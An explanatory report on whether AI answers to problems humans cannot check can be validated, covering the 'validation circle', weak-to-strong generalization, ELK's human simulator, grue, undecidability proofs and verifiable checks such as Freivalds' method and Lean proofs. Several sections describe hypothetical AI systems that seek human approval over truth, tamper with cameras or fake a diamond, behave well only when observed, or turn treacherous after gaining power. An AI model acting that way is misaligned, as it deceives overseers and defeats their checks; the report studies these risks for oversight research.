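# Can AI performance beyond human checking be tested? What is impossible in principle and what is only impractical

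## What the question is, and what "in principle" means

Developers measure how good an AI system is by giving it problems and checking its answers, which works only when someone is able to check them. Researchers and companies also want to use AI on problems whose answers nobody can check, such as open questions in science or programs too long for anyone to read, and they want to know beforehand how far to trust those answers. Whether any test could show this is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about what people can learn about unexamined cases from the ones they have examined.

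Suppose a developer trains a language model on fifty thousand physics problems from textbooks and exams, each with its correct answer. These answers are the *ground truth*, the standard that people or their programs use to mark the model's output. Once people have supplied the ground truth, marking can be automatic. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the stored one, or runs the model's code against predefined tests. The developer tests the trained model on a thousand physics problems held back from training, and it gets 950 right. Then a physicist asks the model what happens to the information about the matter that fell into a black hole after the black hole has evaporated. The model returns a forty-page derivation and a definite answer. Physicists disagree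 about this question and no experiment has settled it, so nobody can mark the answer. The 95 percent score measures the model's accuracy on textbook and exam problems, but the physicist needs to know whether this derivation is correct.

In this report, a problem is *checkable* if qualified people, with the aids they have now, can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and *hard* if they cannot. An exam question that takes a good physicist a week to solve is still checkable if the answer is in the back of the book.

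A model shows *easy-to-hard generalization* if it does well on harder problems after training only on easier, reliably labelled ones. It shows *weak-to-strong generalization* if it becomes more accurate than the weaker model that labelled its training data. Those labels cover hard problems as well as easy ones, but some are wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reports this result for strong models trained on a much weaker model's labels. In both cases, researchers hope the strong model already has the relevant ability from earlier training, so that the supervisor only has to draw it out.

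*Scalable oversight* means using AI help to let people judge work they could not judge alone, for instance by having one model criticise another's output or split a large task into smaller ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) also counts weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization as scalable oversight protocols. Burns and colleagues use the term more narrowly, distinguishing oversight, which improves supervision, from generalization, which is a way of getting past the point where supervision ends. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it keeps these two approaches separate.

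Last, a *bridging assumption* is any claim that connects results on checkable problems to performance on hard ones. An example is "A model that reasons soundly about pendulums and circuits will reason soundly about black holes." The physicist who trusts the forty pages because of the 95 percent relies on something like it.

### The validation circle

In May 2026, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines a plan to hand alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, over to AI agents. People judge much of that research badly, so a developer might train the agents on a related task that people judge well. In one of the paper's examples, the "true task" is designing an experiment that reveals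 whether a model is behaving honestly, and the "training proxy" is predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. An agent could become very good at the proxy without its developer learning whether it can do the true task, because "you cannot directly measure generalisation if you cannot evaluate performance on the true task".

Others had seen the same thing. Burns and colleagues remark in a footnote that for tasks humans cannot evaluate there will be no ground-truth labels, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that verifying weak-to-strong generalization is challenging if people do not know the ground truth. Spelled out for any method that promises good answers to hard problems, the argument runs like this:

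1. Nobody should rely on such a method before it has passed a test on hard problems.
2. A test on hard problems requires their ground truth.
3. Anyone who has that ground truth does not need the method.
4. So where people can test the method they do not need it, and where they need it they cannot test it.

This is the *validation circle*. It shows up in the very measure that researchers use for weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues compare three scores: that of the weak supervisor, that of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels (the student), and that of the same strong model trained on true labels (the ceiling). The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

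PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 70 percent, the PGR is 0.5. All three scores are measured against true answers, and the model that sets the ceiling is also trained on true answers. The team could compute PGR because it used problems with known answers, but nobody could measure any of the three scores for the black hole question.

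The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are weaker than they look. The third, for example, holds if ground truth is either wholly present or wholly absent, but often it is partly available. An institute that can settle a hundred open questions a year, slowly and at great expense, could record a model's answers beforehand, check them against the results, and then use the model on a hundred thousand questions it will never settle itself. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that even a developer with a working oversight protocol might find it cheaper to train on a proxy and keep the protocol for verifying the result.

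They propose two ways out. One is to understand generalization well enough, in theory and by experiment, to predict performance on the true task from performance on the proxy. That rejects premise 1, since a good enough prediction would replace the test. The other is to become able to evaluate the true task, for instance through scalable oversight, which would meet the requirement in premise 2. (Proofs and other indirect checks challenge premise 2 itself.) The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), makes nearly the same distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and adds that most real evaluation mixes the two. He is unsure how far techniques for helping people judge outputs can go. For example, he thinks it seems hard to use them to get average crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory.

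Prediction needs a bridging assumption, which Bowkis and colleagues break into three parts. For the physics model, the first would be that skill at textbook problems goes with skill at open questions. The second would be that this still holds when the questions come from working physicists instead of examiners, and the third that the model performs as well in use as it did in training. They worry less about the last two because developers have promising ways to handle such changes of setting, including continued training on data from actual use. The circle rules out direct evidence only for the first part.

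### Producing an answer and checking one

This circularity arises only when people cannot check an answer, not merely because they cannot produce it. For example, no one knows a practical way to factor a 600-digit product of two large primes with today's computers, but if a model returns two numbers, a laptop can multiply them in well under a second to see whether they are correct.

The literature does not always distinguish tasks that are hard to do from tasks that are hard to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the case of a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI, which fits both the factoring problem and the black hole. But many oversight methods depend on the distinction, since they exploit the fact that evaluating is often easier than generating, as Burns and colleagues observe.

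Checking can fail because there is too much to check. If a model wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, people could not reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Checking can also fail because people judge the task poorly, which is different from having no explicit rule. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success, but some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can see whether a picture contains a bus, for example, without being able to write down how they know. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

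People do not always know which tasks those are. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and the field gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of eminent physicists marking papers on light in 1880 would have agreed with one another and been wrong. People can therefore miss the circle when a hard problem looks checkable.

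### Three grades of "untestable"

People may call a claim "untestable" because they cannot test it in practice or because it cannot be tested even in principle. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer drew this distinction for verification in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936, reprinted 1952). He used it in a theory of meaning under which a sentence states a fact only if some observation would count for or against it. Most philosophers had abandoned that theory by the 1960s, but the distinction does not depend on it, because one can ask whether a claim is testable without holding that untestable claims are nonsense.

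The strictest grade is logical, meaning that no possible evidence could distinguish the hypothesis from its rival. Ayer's example was the metaphysician F. H. Bradley's claim that "the Absolute" enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. Nobody can describe an observation that would settle whether this is true. Claims about AI systems are seldom untestable in this sense. More often, two rules agree on every answer people can mark but differ on the rest. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Marked answers then cannot distinguish the rules, though another kind of evidence might.

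The second grade is computational. We know what evidence would decide the question, but no feasible computation could obtain it. Suppose a model's answer is that no setting of 300 on-off switches satisfies a certain list of constraints. Trying every setting would settle this, but there are 2^300 of them, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the answer had instead been a setting that works, anyone could have tested it quickly. No one knows a way to check the negative answer that is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

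The importance of this grade is open to dispute. The first work on AI debate, in 2018, assumed a human judge who can solve only problems in the class P, roughly those a computer can solve in reasonable time, and an AI that can solve any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is thought to be a far larger class, because it limits the computer's memory but allows astronomically long running times. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that no AI, however superhuman, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems such as the switch problem, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. That seems right, and it makes the computational grade somewhat less worrying, because when the model cannot find the answer either, the lack of a check does not deprive people of a reliable answer. It is more worrying when a model has learned from data to do something that people cannot verify, and complexity classes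 are a poor guide to how common such cases are.

The third grade is practical. Ayer's example, from 1936, was the proposition that there are mountains on the farther side of the moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew what he would have to see, so he called the proposition verifiable in principle though not in practice. Twenty-three years later, on 7 October 1959, the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side as it passed the moon. According to NASA's *First Close-up of the Far Side of Moon* (2018), it took 29 photographs covering 70 percent of that side. They were noisy and of low resolution, but good enough to make out many features.

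The photographs also showed, unexpectedly, that the far side lacks maria, the large dark plains of cooled lava that cover a substantial fraction of the side facing the earth. NASA's *First Photo of the Lunar Far Side* (2025) describes this as the most striking difference in the pictures. An astronomer in 1936 who reasoned from the visible half of the moon to the hidden half would have been using a bridging assumption, and would have wrongly expected maria on the far side.

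A verdict of "untestable in practice" therefore needs a date and a reason. The test may be too slow, too expensive or too dangerous, or it may require a method that nobody has invented. The black hole question is an extreme case of a test that is too slow. The laws of physics do not forbid watching a black hole evaporate, but one as heavy as the sun would take vastly longer than the present age of the universe to disappear.

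### Which claim is on trial

"The system performs well on hard problems" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be nearly worthless for another.

The claim that an AI performs well on problems humans can't check may mean that its average score is high. This is the least demanding claim statistically, and the only obstacle to testing it is getting the answers marked. If someone could mark the answers to a random thousand hard problems, we would know the average over all such problems to within about three percentage points, at 95 percent confidence.

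It may instead mean that the system makes no serious errors, or almost none. Tests could not establish this with certainty even if we had the correct answer to every test problem, and this limit is not specific to AI. Ayer argued that no finite series of observations can establish with certainty a general proposition such as "arsenic is poisonous". Observations can only make it probable, which he called verification in the weak sense, and he thought that anyone who demands more must reject all of science. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. After 3,000 randomly chosen problems without a serious error, we can say with 95 percent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one in a thousand answers. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million answers without a serious error. A developer will struggle to get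 that level of assurance for textbook physics, and even more so for black holes.

The third meaning concerns whether the system aims at true answers or at answers that people approve. "Aims" is shorthand here for the rule that training has built into the system. Burns and colleagues concede that a strong model might learn to imitate its weak supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes, because training rewards that imitation. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. On checkable problems, the true answer and the approved answer are almost always the same, so one cannot tell from the marks which aim the training has instilled.

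A good average score would not show whether a system aims at truth or at approval, because the truth is often persuasive and a system that aims at approval may be right most of the time. A system that aims at truth can also be wrong. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means that a model reports what it believes, from truthfulness, which requires the report to be true. An honest model can be mistaken about black holes. For the physicist with forty pages to read, the difference between the two aims matters most when the answer is wrong. An honest mistake may leave a gap in the derivation that a careful reader can find, but a mistake that survived training because reviewers tend to miss that kind of mistake will probably get past the physicist too.

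## The logical part: several rules can fit every answer people can check

A physics model that scores 95 percent on exam problems could have learned one of at least two rules in training. The truth rule is to give the true answer, and the approval rule is to give the answer a human marker would accept. Both rules give the same answers on problems people can check, but they can differ on the black hole question, which nobody can mark.

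This is the best reason to think that performance beyond human checking is untestable in principle. A developer who adds another fifty thousand exam problems learns nothing about which rule the model follows, because both rules fit the new answers just as well as the old ones.

### What a thousand correct marks are worth

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. It gives the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence as the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

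odds after = odds before × P(evidence | truth rule) ÷ P(evidence | approval rule).

Suppose a developer starts out 70 percent confident that the model follows the truth rule and 30 percent confident that it follows the approval rule. The model then answers a thousand checkable problems correctly. Either rule was certain to produce this result, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds are still 70 to 30. A million more correct answers to such problems would not change them. The same is true if the model makes mistakes at the same rate under either rule. If that rate is 5 percent, then 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones are equally probable under both rules, and the ratio is again 1.

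Now suppose the developer had also given the model an open question on which most physicists leaned one way, and had put its answer in a sealed envelope. A long and expensive experiment later shows that the majority was wrong. Say that a system following the truth rule had a 0.9 chance of giving the unpopular answer, and a system following the approval rule only a 0.2 chance. If the envelope holds the unpopular answer, the odds become

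(70 ÷ 30) × (0.9 ÷ 0.2) = 10.5,

which puts the truth rule at about 91 percent. If the envelope holds the majority's answer, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.8 and the truth rule drops to about 23 percent.

A single observation can therefore help tell the rules apart, which a million marks could not do. Answers to problems where truth and approval coincide can't separate the rules, but there is no logical barrier to using other kinds of evidence. The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 are invented, and a real developer would need grounds for them. If the model is so weak at physics that it has only a 0.3 chance of finding the unpopular answer even when it follows the truth rule, the same envelope raises 70 percent only to 78.

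Marks can also mislead because even reliable markers make some mistakes. Suppose they accept a wrong answer and reject the right one on one problem in 200, and the model gets full marks on a thousand problems. A system that always followed the approval rule would be certain to get full marks, while one that always gave the true answer would have only about a 0.7 percent chance, because the markers would have to make no mistakes on any of the thousand problems. A perfect score should therefore lower the developer's confidence in the truth rule from 70 percent to about 1.5 percent. Real results will be less clear, because real systems make mistakes for many reasons, and a thousand-question test is too small to reliably detect a difference of half a percentage point between two systems that both score about 95 percent.

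### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known version of the two rules comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to videos they like.

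Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. An action can produce a pleasing video by protecting the diamond, but also by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly in the last two cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering or the swap in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an extra part, the reporter, which uses that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

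People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, such as ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that what it learns generalizes from these easy cases to hard ones. To say precisely how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the humans reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depends on which, that can be used to calculate how probable the unseen variables are given the seen ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that the training might produce.

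The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into ones that people use. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and reports "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

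The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers to the training questions, so they have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find", gradient descent being the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss. Human labelling mistakes favour the wrong one, the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes, while the direct translator's correct answers increase its loss.

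Labels from somebody who knows more than the observers can rule out some wrong reporters, but not all of them. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. This person exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred weaknesses, passes. It fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

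AI assistants might then teach the operator more. The bad reporter would then imitate the best-informed human, and it would fail wherever the predictor has learned something that the assistants could not explain within the budget. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because learning to predict may take much less compute than learning to explain. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does, and expect that the second could well take far more compute to train. A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let humans predict best and have them adopt it. They object that the best such picture may contain no variable for "diamond", in which case people could use it to label only the video itself.

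Each remedy extends the range of problems that people can check, and each time a new approval rule fits the extended range. This follows logically, because the rule "give the answer this procedure would accept" gets full marks from any marking procedure. The range of problems a procedure can check is a separate question. For AI assistants, Christiano and colleagues' argument relies on a limit on computation. They want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it. With unlimited computation, the explanations might catch up with the predictions, so this particular obstacle is practical.

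The counterexamples in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" show what could happen, not what is likely to happen. The paper describes its method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails. The breaker wins by finding any possible case, however improbable. According to the paper, it is plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already has to work out what is going on and translating this may be the most natural way to answer. The paper reports no experiment that tests this.

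One idea from ARC's later prize competition was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a plain human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A bad reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and pick, roughly at random, one of the situations that a human would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state but still be worthless. Where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating, so a preference for simple, fast reporters would not rule it out.

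### Green emeralds and grue ones

This problem is older than AI. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience never logically guarantees anything about cases nobody has experienced. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman agrees in *The New Riddle of Induction* that "what has happened imposes no logical restrictions on what will happen", and then adds a further difficulty.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is green, and if the date is in the future, every one is also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about the emeralds people will dig up after the date. The date in grue's definition doesn't settle whether grue is artificial, because people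 who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

The approval rule differs from the truth rule roughly as grue differs from green, with the limit of human checking in place of the date. If Goodman's riddle shows that we can't learn from any test how an AI performs on hard problems, it also shows that nobody can know what colour the next emerald will be. People do know this, so the argument must be missing something, and philosophers have made several suggestions as to what it is.

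In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), Larry Laudan argues that arguments of this kind confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. He was responding to scholars in many disciplines who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, had come to appeal casually to underdetermination to show that something other than evidence must decide what scientists believe. Some of them held that it was often political interest or the pursuit of power. Laudan replies that a hypothesis can be free of contradiction, fit every observation and still be silly. In Bayesian terms, the grue hypothesis starts with a prior probability of perhaps one in a billion. Observing emeralds doesn't lower this further, but it is already low enough. Infinitely many rivals may fit the evidence, but that matters little if their probabilities add up to almost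 nothing.

Goodman's claim that no account of induction could ever favour green over grue depends on a perfect symmetry between the two. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that the symmetry is perfect only in contrived circumstances. Ordinarily, there are facts that favour one over the other. Emeralds, for example, are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and the way these absorb light doesn't depend on whether anyone examined the stone before a given date.

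Norton's wider theory is that there is no universal rule of induction, and that local facts justify each inference. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, it is safe to infer that all samples do, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. Inferring that all wax melts at 91 °C because some samples do has the same logical form, but it would be foolish, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. A developer who reasons from textbook physics to black holes therefore needs to know whether a trained network's ability in physics is uniform, like bismuth, or a mixture, like wax. That is a factual question about the network, and counting correct answers will not settle it.

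Norton accepts that these local facts rest on earlier inductions and that the reasoning is therefore circular. He denies that this does any harm, because the inductions support one another like the stones of an arch. Archaeologists, for example, tested radiocarbon dating on objects whose ages they knew from historical records, and later used it to correct other historical dates. This was legitimate because the two methods could have disagreed. The same condition applies to an AI and the people who mark its answers. If they learn physics partly from the model while it learns from their marks, their agreement with it counts as evidence only if they could have discovered a disagreement.

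*The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. The truth rule and the approval rule are a case of the *contrastive* kind, because both fit every answer people can check. The *holist* kind arises because a theory makes predictions only together with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't settle whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions. Similarly, if a panel of physicists rejects a model's answer, the developer can blame the model or the panel. In 1880 a panel would have wrongly rejected an answer that did without the aether.

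Contrastive underdetermination is often *transient*, meaning that current evidence does not settle which theory is right but later evidence may. This fits the sealed envelope well. But the rival theories that matter may be ones nobody has thought of. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, credits Kyle Stanford with reviving this worry in 2001 after Lawrence Sklar raised it in 1975. Stanford's evidence comes from the history of science, where scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had while failing to conceive of a later one that their evidence supported just as well.

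This affects the calculation above, which assumed that the truth rule and the approval rule were the only candidates. We can reserve 10 percent of the prior probability for rules that no one has thought of and divide the rest 70 to 30 as before. If an unknown rule would also have produced the unpopular answer with a probability of 0.9, the envelope raises the probability of the truth rule to about 80 percent instead of 91. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine the right prior probability for a rule that nobody has described.

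### Why the approval rule is a better rival than grue

Laudan's reply works against grue because no reasonable person gives that hypothesis a serious prior probability. The approval rule is much more plausible. It mentions no date or boundary and can be stated in one short sentence. Training could also produce it, whereas digging up emeralds does nothing to make them grue. The training labels are human judgements, so a system that predicts human judgements is, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". Rewarding a model for answers that people approve may well make it seek approval.

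Norton's reply holds up better. The two rules are not symmetrical, because one answer depends on what black holes do and the other on what physicists believe about them. A system has to compute each answer differently, and this leaves traces that a researcher might find in its behaviour or internal workings. Even its answers to hard problems give some evidence of which rule it follows. If reviewers firmly reject an answer, this counts against the approval rule, whether or not anyone knows the truth. It counts only weakly in favour of the truth rule, because a model that was guessing would also give answers that reviewers reject.

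The logical argument shows that the rules fit equally well with the answers people can mark. It doesn't establish which rule training will produce, so the 70 and the 30 have to come from facts about training. Christiano and colleagues offer considerations on both sides, but neither side seems strong enough to justify much confidence in a particular number.

### An argument from finite tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved much more. In a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (January 2025), he calls alignment "a fool's errand" and summarises a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*. He argues that people can place a language model in an unlimited number of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is infinite for all practical purposes. Researchers can examine only a tiny subset of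 these situations, whether they prompt the model or study its internal workings. He compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells humans the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. Both fit all the data available before that date. He concludes that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late.

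This is the grue problem with a date that was in the near future when the argument was made. That date has now passed without any AI gaining power over humanity, so the treacherous function and the honest one never gave different outputs. Anyone who wants to keep the argument can choose a later date.

Arvan's argument proves that no finite set of observations entails how a system will behave in all future conditions. Ayer made the same point about the proposition that arsenic is poisonous. The argument does not show that the observations leave the treacherous function as probable as the honest one, or even probable enough to worry about. If it did, it would also rule out knowing that bread will still be nourishing next year, since the rule "bread nourishes until 1 January, then poisons" fits every meal so far.

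Arvan's argument would also rule out his own proposals. He thinks police, military and social practices that deter misconduct can get adequate behaviour from AI, as they do from people. But all the evidence that deterrence works comes from a finite number of past cases, and the rule "responds to deterrence until it has enough power, then stops" fits them all. He also predicts that misaligned models would probably hide their goals just long enough to cause harm, which is the kind of inductive claim about untested conditions that his argument was supposed to rule out.

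The tiny size of the subset people can check also matters little. A poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a country of 200 million as for one of two million, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. The trouble is that the sample can't include hard problems or situations in which an AI holds real power. For real power, this is partly because running the test might itself be too dangerous, a practical limit that deserves separate treatment.

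Some of the article's supporting remarks contain a better argument. Arvan writes that language models detect when people are testing them and give the responses they predict will satisfy the experimenters. If so, "behave well when observed" is a much more serious rival than any rule with a date in it. Like the approval rule, it is simple to state, and training could plausibly produce it. Whether a particular model follows it is a difficult empirical question, but the fact that the rule is conceivable does not make the question impossible to answer.

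### Arguments from undecidability

Other proofs come from computer science. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property is trivial. A trivial property is one that every program has or none does. "Gives only acceptable answers" is not trivial, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no checker can read the code of any AI and always decide correctly whether all its outputs are acceptable. The paper explains this with an AI built to defeat such a checker. The AI contains the checker and a copy of its own code, and it runs the checker on itself. If the verdict is "acceptable", it produces an unacceptable output, and if the verdict is "unacceptable", it behaves well, so the checker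 is wrong about this AI whatever it decides. The formal proof shows that such a checker could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops running, and which Turing proved no program can solve.

As Melo and colleagues recount, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) had used similar reasoning to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI, whether it will harm humans or whether people could contain it. Brcic and Yampolskiy have collected related impossibility results.

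These theorems rule out only a single method that works for every system. Melo and colleagues point out that the theorems concern arbitrary systems, and nobody has to build an arbitrary system. Engineers can combine a finite set of components and operations with proven properties into an endless series of systems that provably keep those properties. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever crash, yet researchers have proved that one operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification. Verification tools can also give up on a program they cannot handle, whereas the checker that Rice's theorem rules out would always have to give an answer. The lack of a procedure that works for every program therefore doesn't rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe.

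A fixed neural network is also an easier case than an arbitrary program because each layer does a set amount of computation, so a single pass through the network always ends. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and someone could in theory try them all. Melo and colleagues call the question decidable but intractable. For a language model that reads only a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible prompts, so checking every one is possible in principle but not in practice. Melo and colleagues add that a model may no longer be guaranteed to halt when a developer runs it in a loop, as an agent that keeps acting on its own outputs, and they suggest limiting the number of steps.

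Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that even if machines are finite, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible hardware configurations. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. He concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed configuration, although it may require a prohibitive amount of computation. A developer who wants to know about one model in its own data centre is asking about a fixed configuration.

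He demands more because a general AI may rewrite itself, and no one can say in advance what it will become. He proves that, for a broad class of self-modifications, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a given modification leaves its safety status unchanged. From this he infers that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and predict whether its next version will be safe. This inference fails on his own example, where a program counts as safe if it produces an output for every input, and the modification turns any program into one that produces an output for no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore predictably unsafe. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the present version is safe, but his inference assumes that the present version is already known to be safe. His conclusion does hold for some self-modifications, whose results no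 algorithm can predict even when the present version is safe. But developers could forbid modifications of that kind, or permit only those that come with a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita illustrates intractability with chess, where every position has a correct move but there are far too many positions to search. The example also shows how little we can learn about performance from such results. Nobody can prove that a leading chess program plays perfectly, but anyone can establish that it beats the best human players, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

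Open questions in physics have no such rules, and the reply from Melo and colleagues is of limited use for them too. Melo and colleagues describe a guarantee that takes less work than exhaustive checking. A developer adds a judge, a program that reads each question and answer and accepts or rejects the answer, and the system replaces every rejected answer with a harmless stock reply that the judge accepts. If the original model always halts, the combined system is certain to give only acceptable answers. They admit that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A few lines of code would be enough for factoring, but for the black hole question the judge would have to be based on what physicists now believe. It would then guarantee only that physicists approve of the forty pages, and a system following the approval rule already produces answers they approve of without any filter.

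## Testing an answer without already knowing it

The validation circle assumes that a test on hard problems requires their ground truth. Software testers faced the same difficulty long before language models, because people often write a program to find out something they do not know. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker used *oracle* to mean a way of deciding whether a program's output is correct. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

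Weyuker observed that testers in the second situation can often say with confidence that a particular output is wrong, even when they cannot say what the right one is. They can also have a second team write the same program independently and compare the outputs. This only works if the two teams make different mistakes. It is a weak check on language models because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI agents may share weights, training data and training processes, which makes their errors more likely to coincide. For example, two models may agree about black holes because they learned from the same mistaken papers.

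### Checking a product with a random vector

Some checks are far stronger. Suppose an AI system multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than three hundred years to do them by hand. The system returns a matrix C, and we want to know whether C equals AB without repeating the work.

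The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to do this in the 1970s. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a vector r, a column of 1,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies C by r. If C equals AB, then A(Br) and Cr are the same, so any difference between them proves that C is wrong. Each of the three steps takes about a million multiplications, so one trial takes about three million instead of a billion.

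A wrong C can pass a trial by luck. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is d × r_j plus terms that depend on the other coin tosses. Whatever those terms add up to, the sum is zero for at most one of the two possible values of r_j. A wrong C therefore passes each trial with probability at most 1/2, and passes twenty independent trials with probability less than one in a million. The twenty trials take 60 million multiplications, which is 6 percent of the original work.

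This probability depends only on the checker's coin tosses. As long as the system cannot predict the vector, it doesn't matter how developers trained it, how it did on smaller matrices or whether it is trying to deceive anyone, so the check needs no bridging assumption about the system. But the check relies on a special property of multiplication, that a single wrong entry affects at least half of all random combinations. By contrast, a mistake on page 12 of the physicist's forty-page derivation may leave the other thirty-nine pages looking normal.

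### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proof works for a much wider range of questions. People or AI systems can write a mathematical proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program can then check every step against the rules of logic. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author, but a person still has to check that the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it express the intended question.

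In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on open problems in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, one file in the release lists the twelve main theorems and the axioms each one uses. Anyone checking that the formal theorems match the claims can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

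On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a larger and more mixed set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction in the other two, which depended on the first. OpenAI revised another fourteen, some to repair proofs and others to clarify hypotheses or correct a citation.

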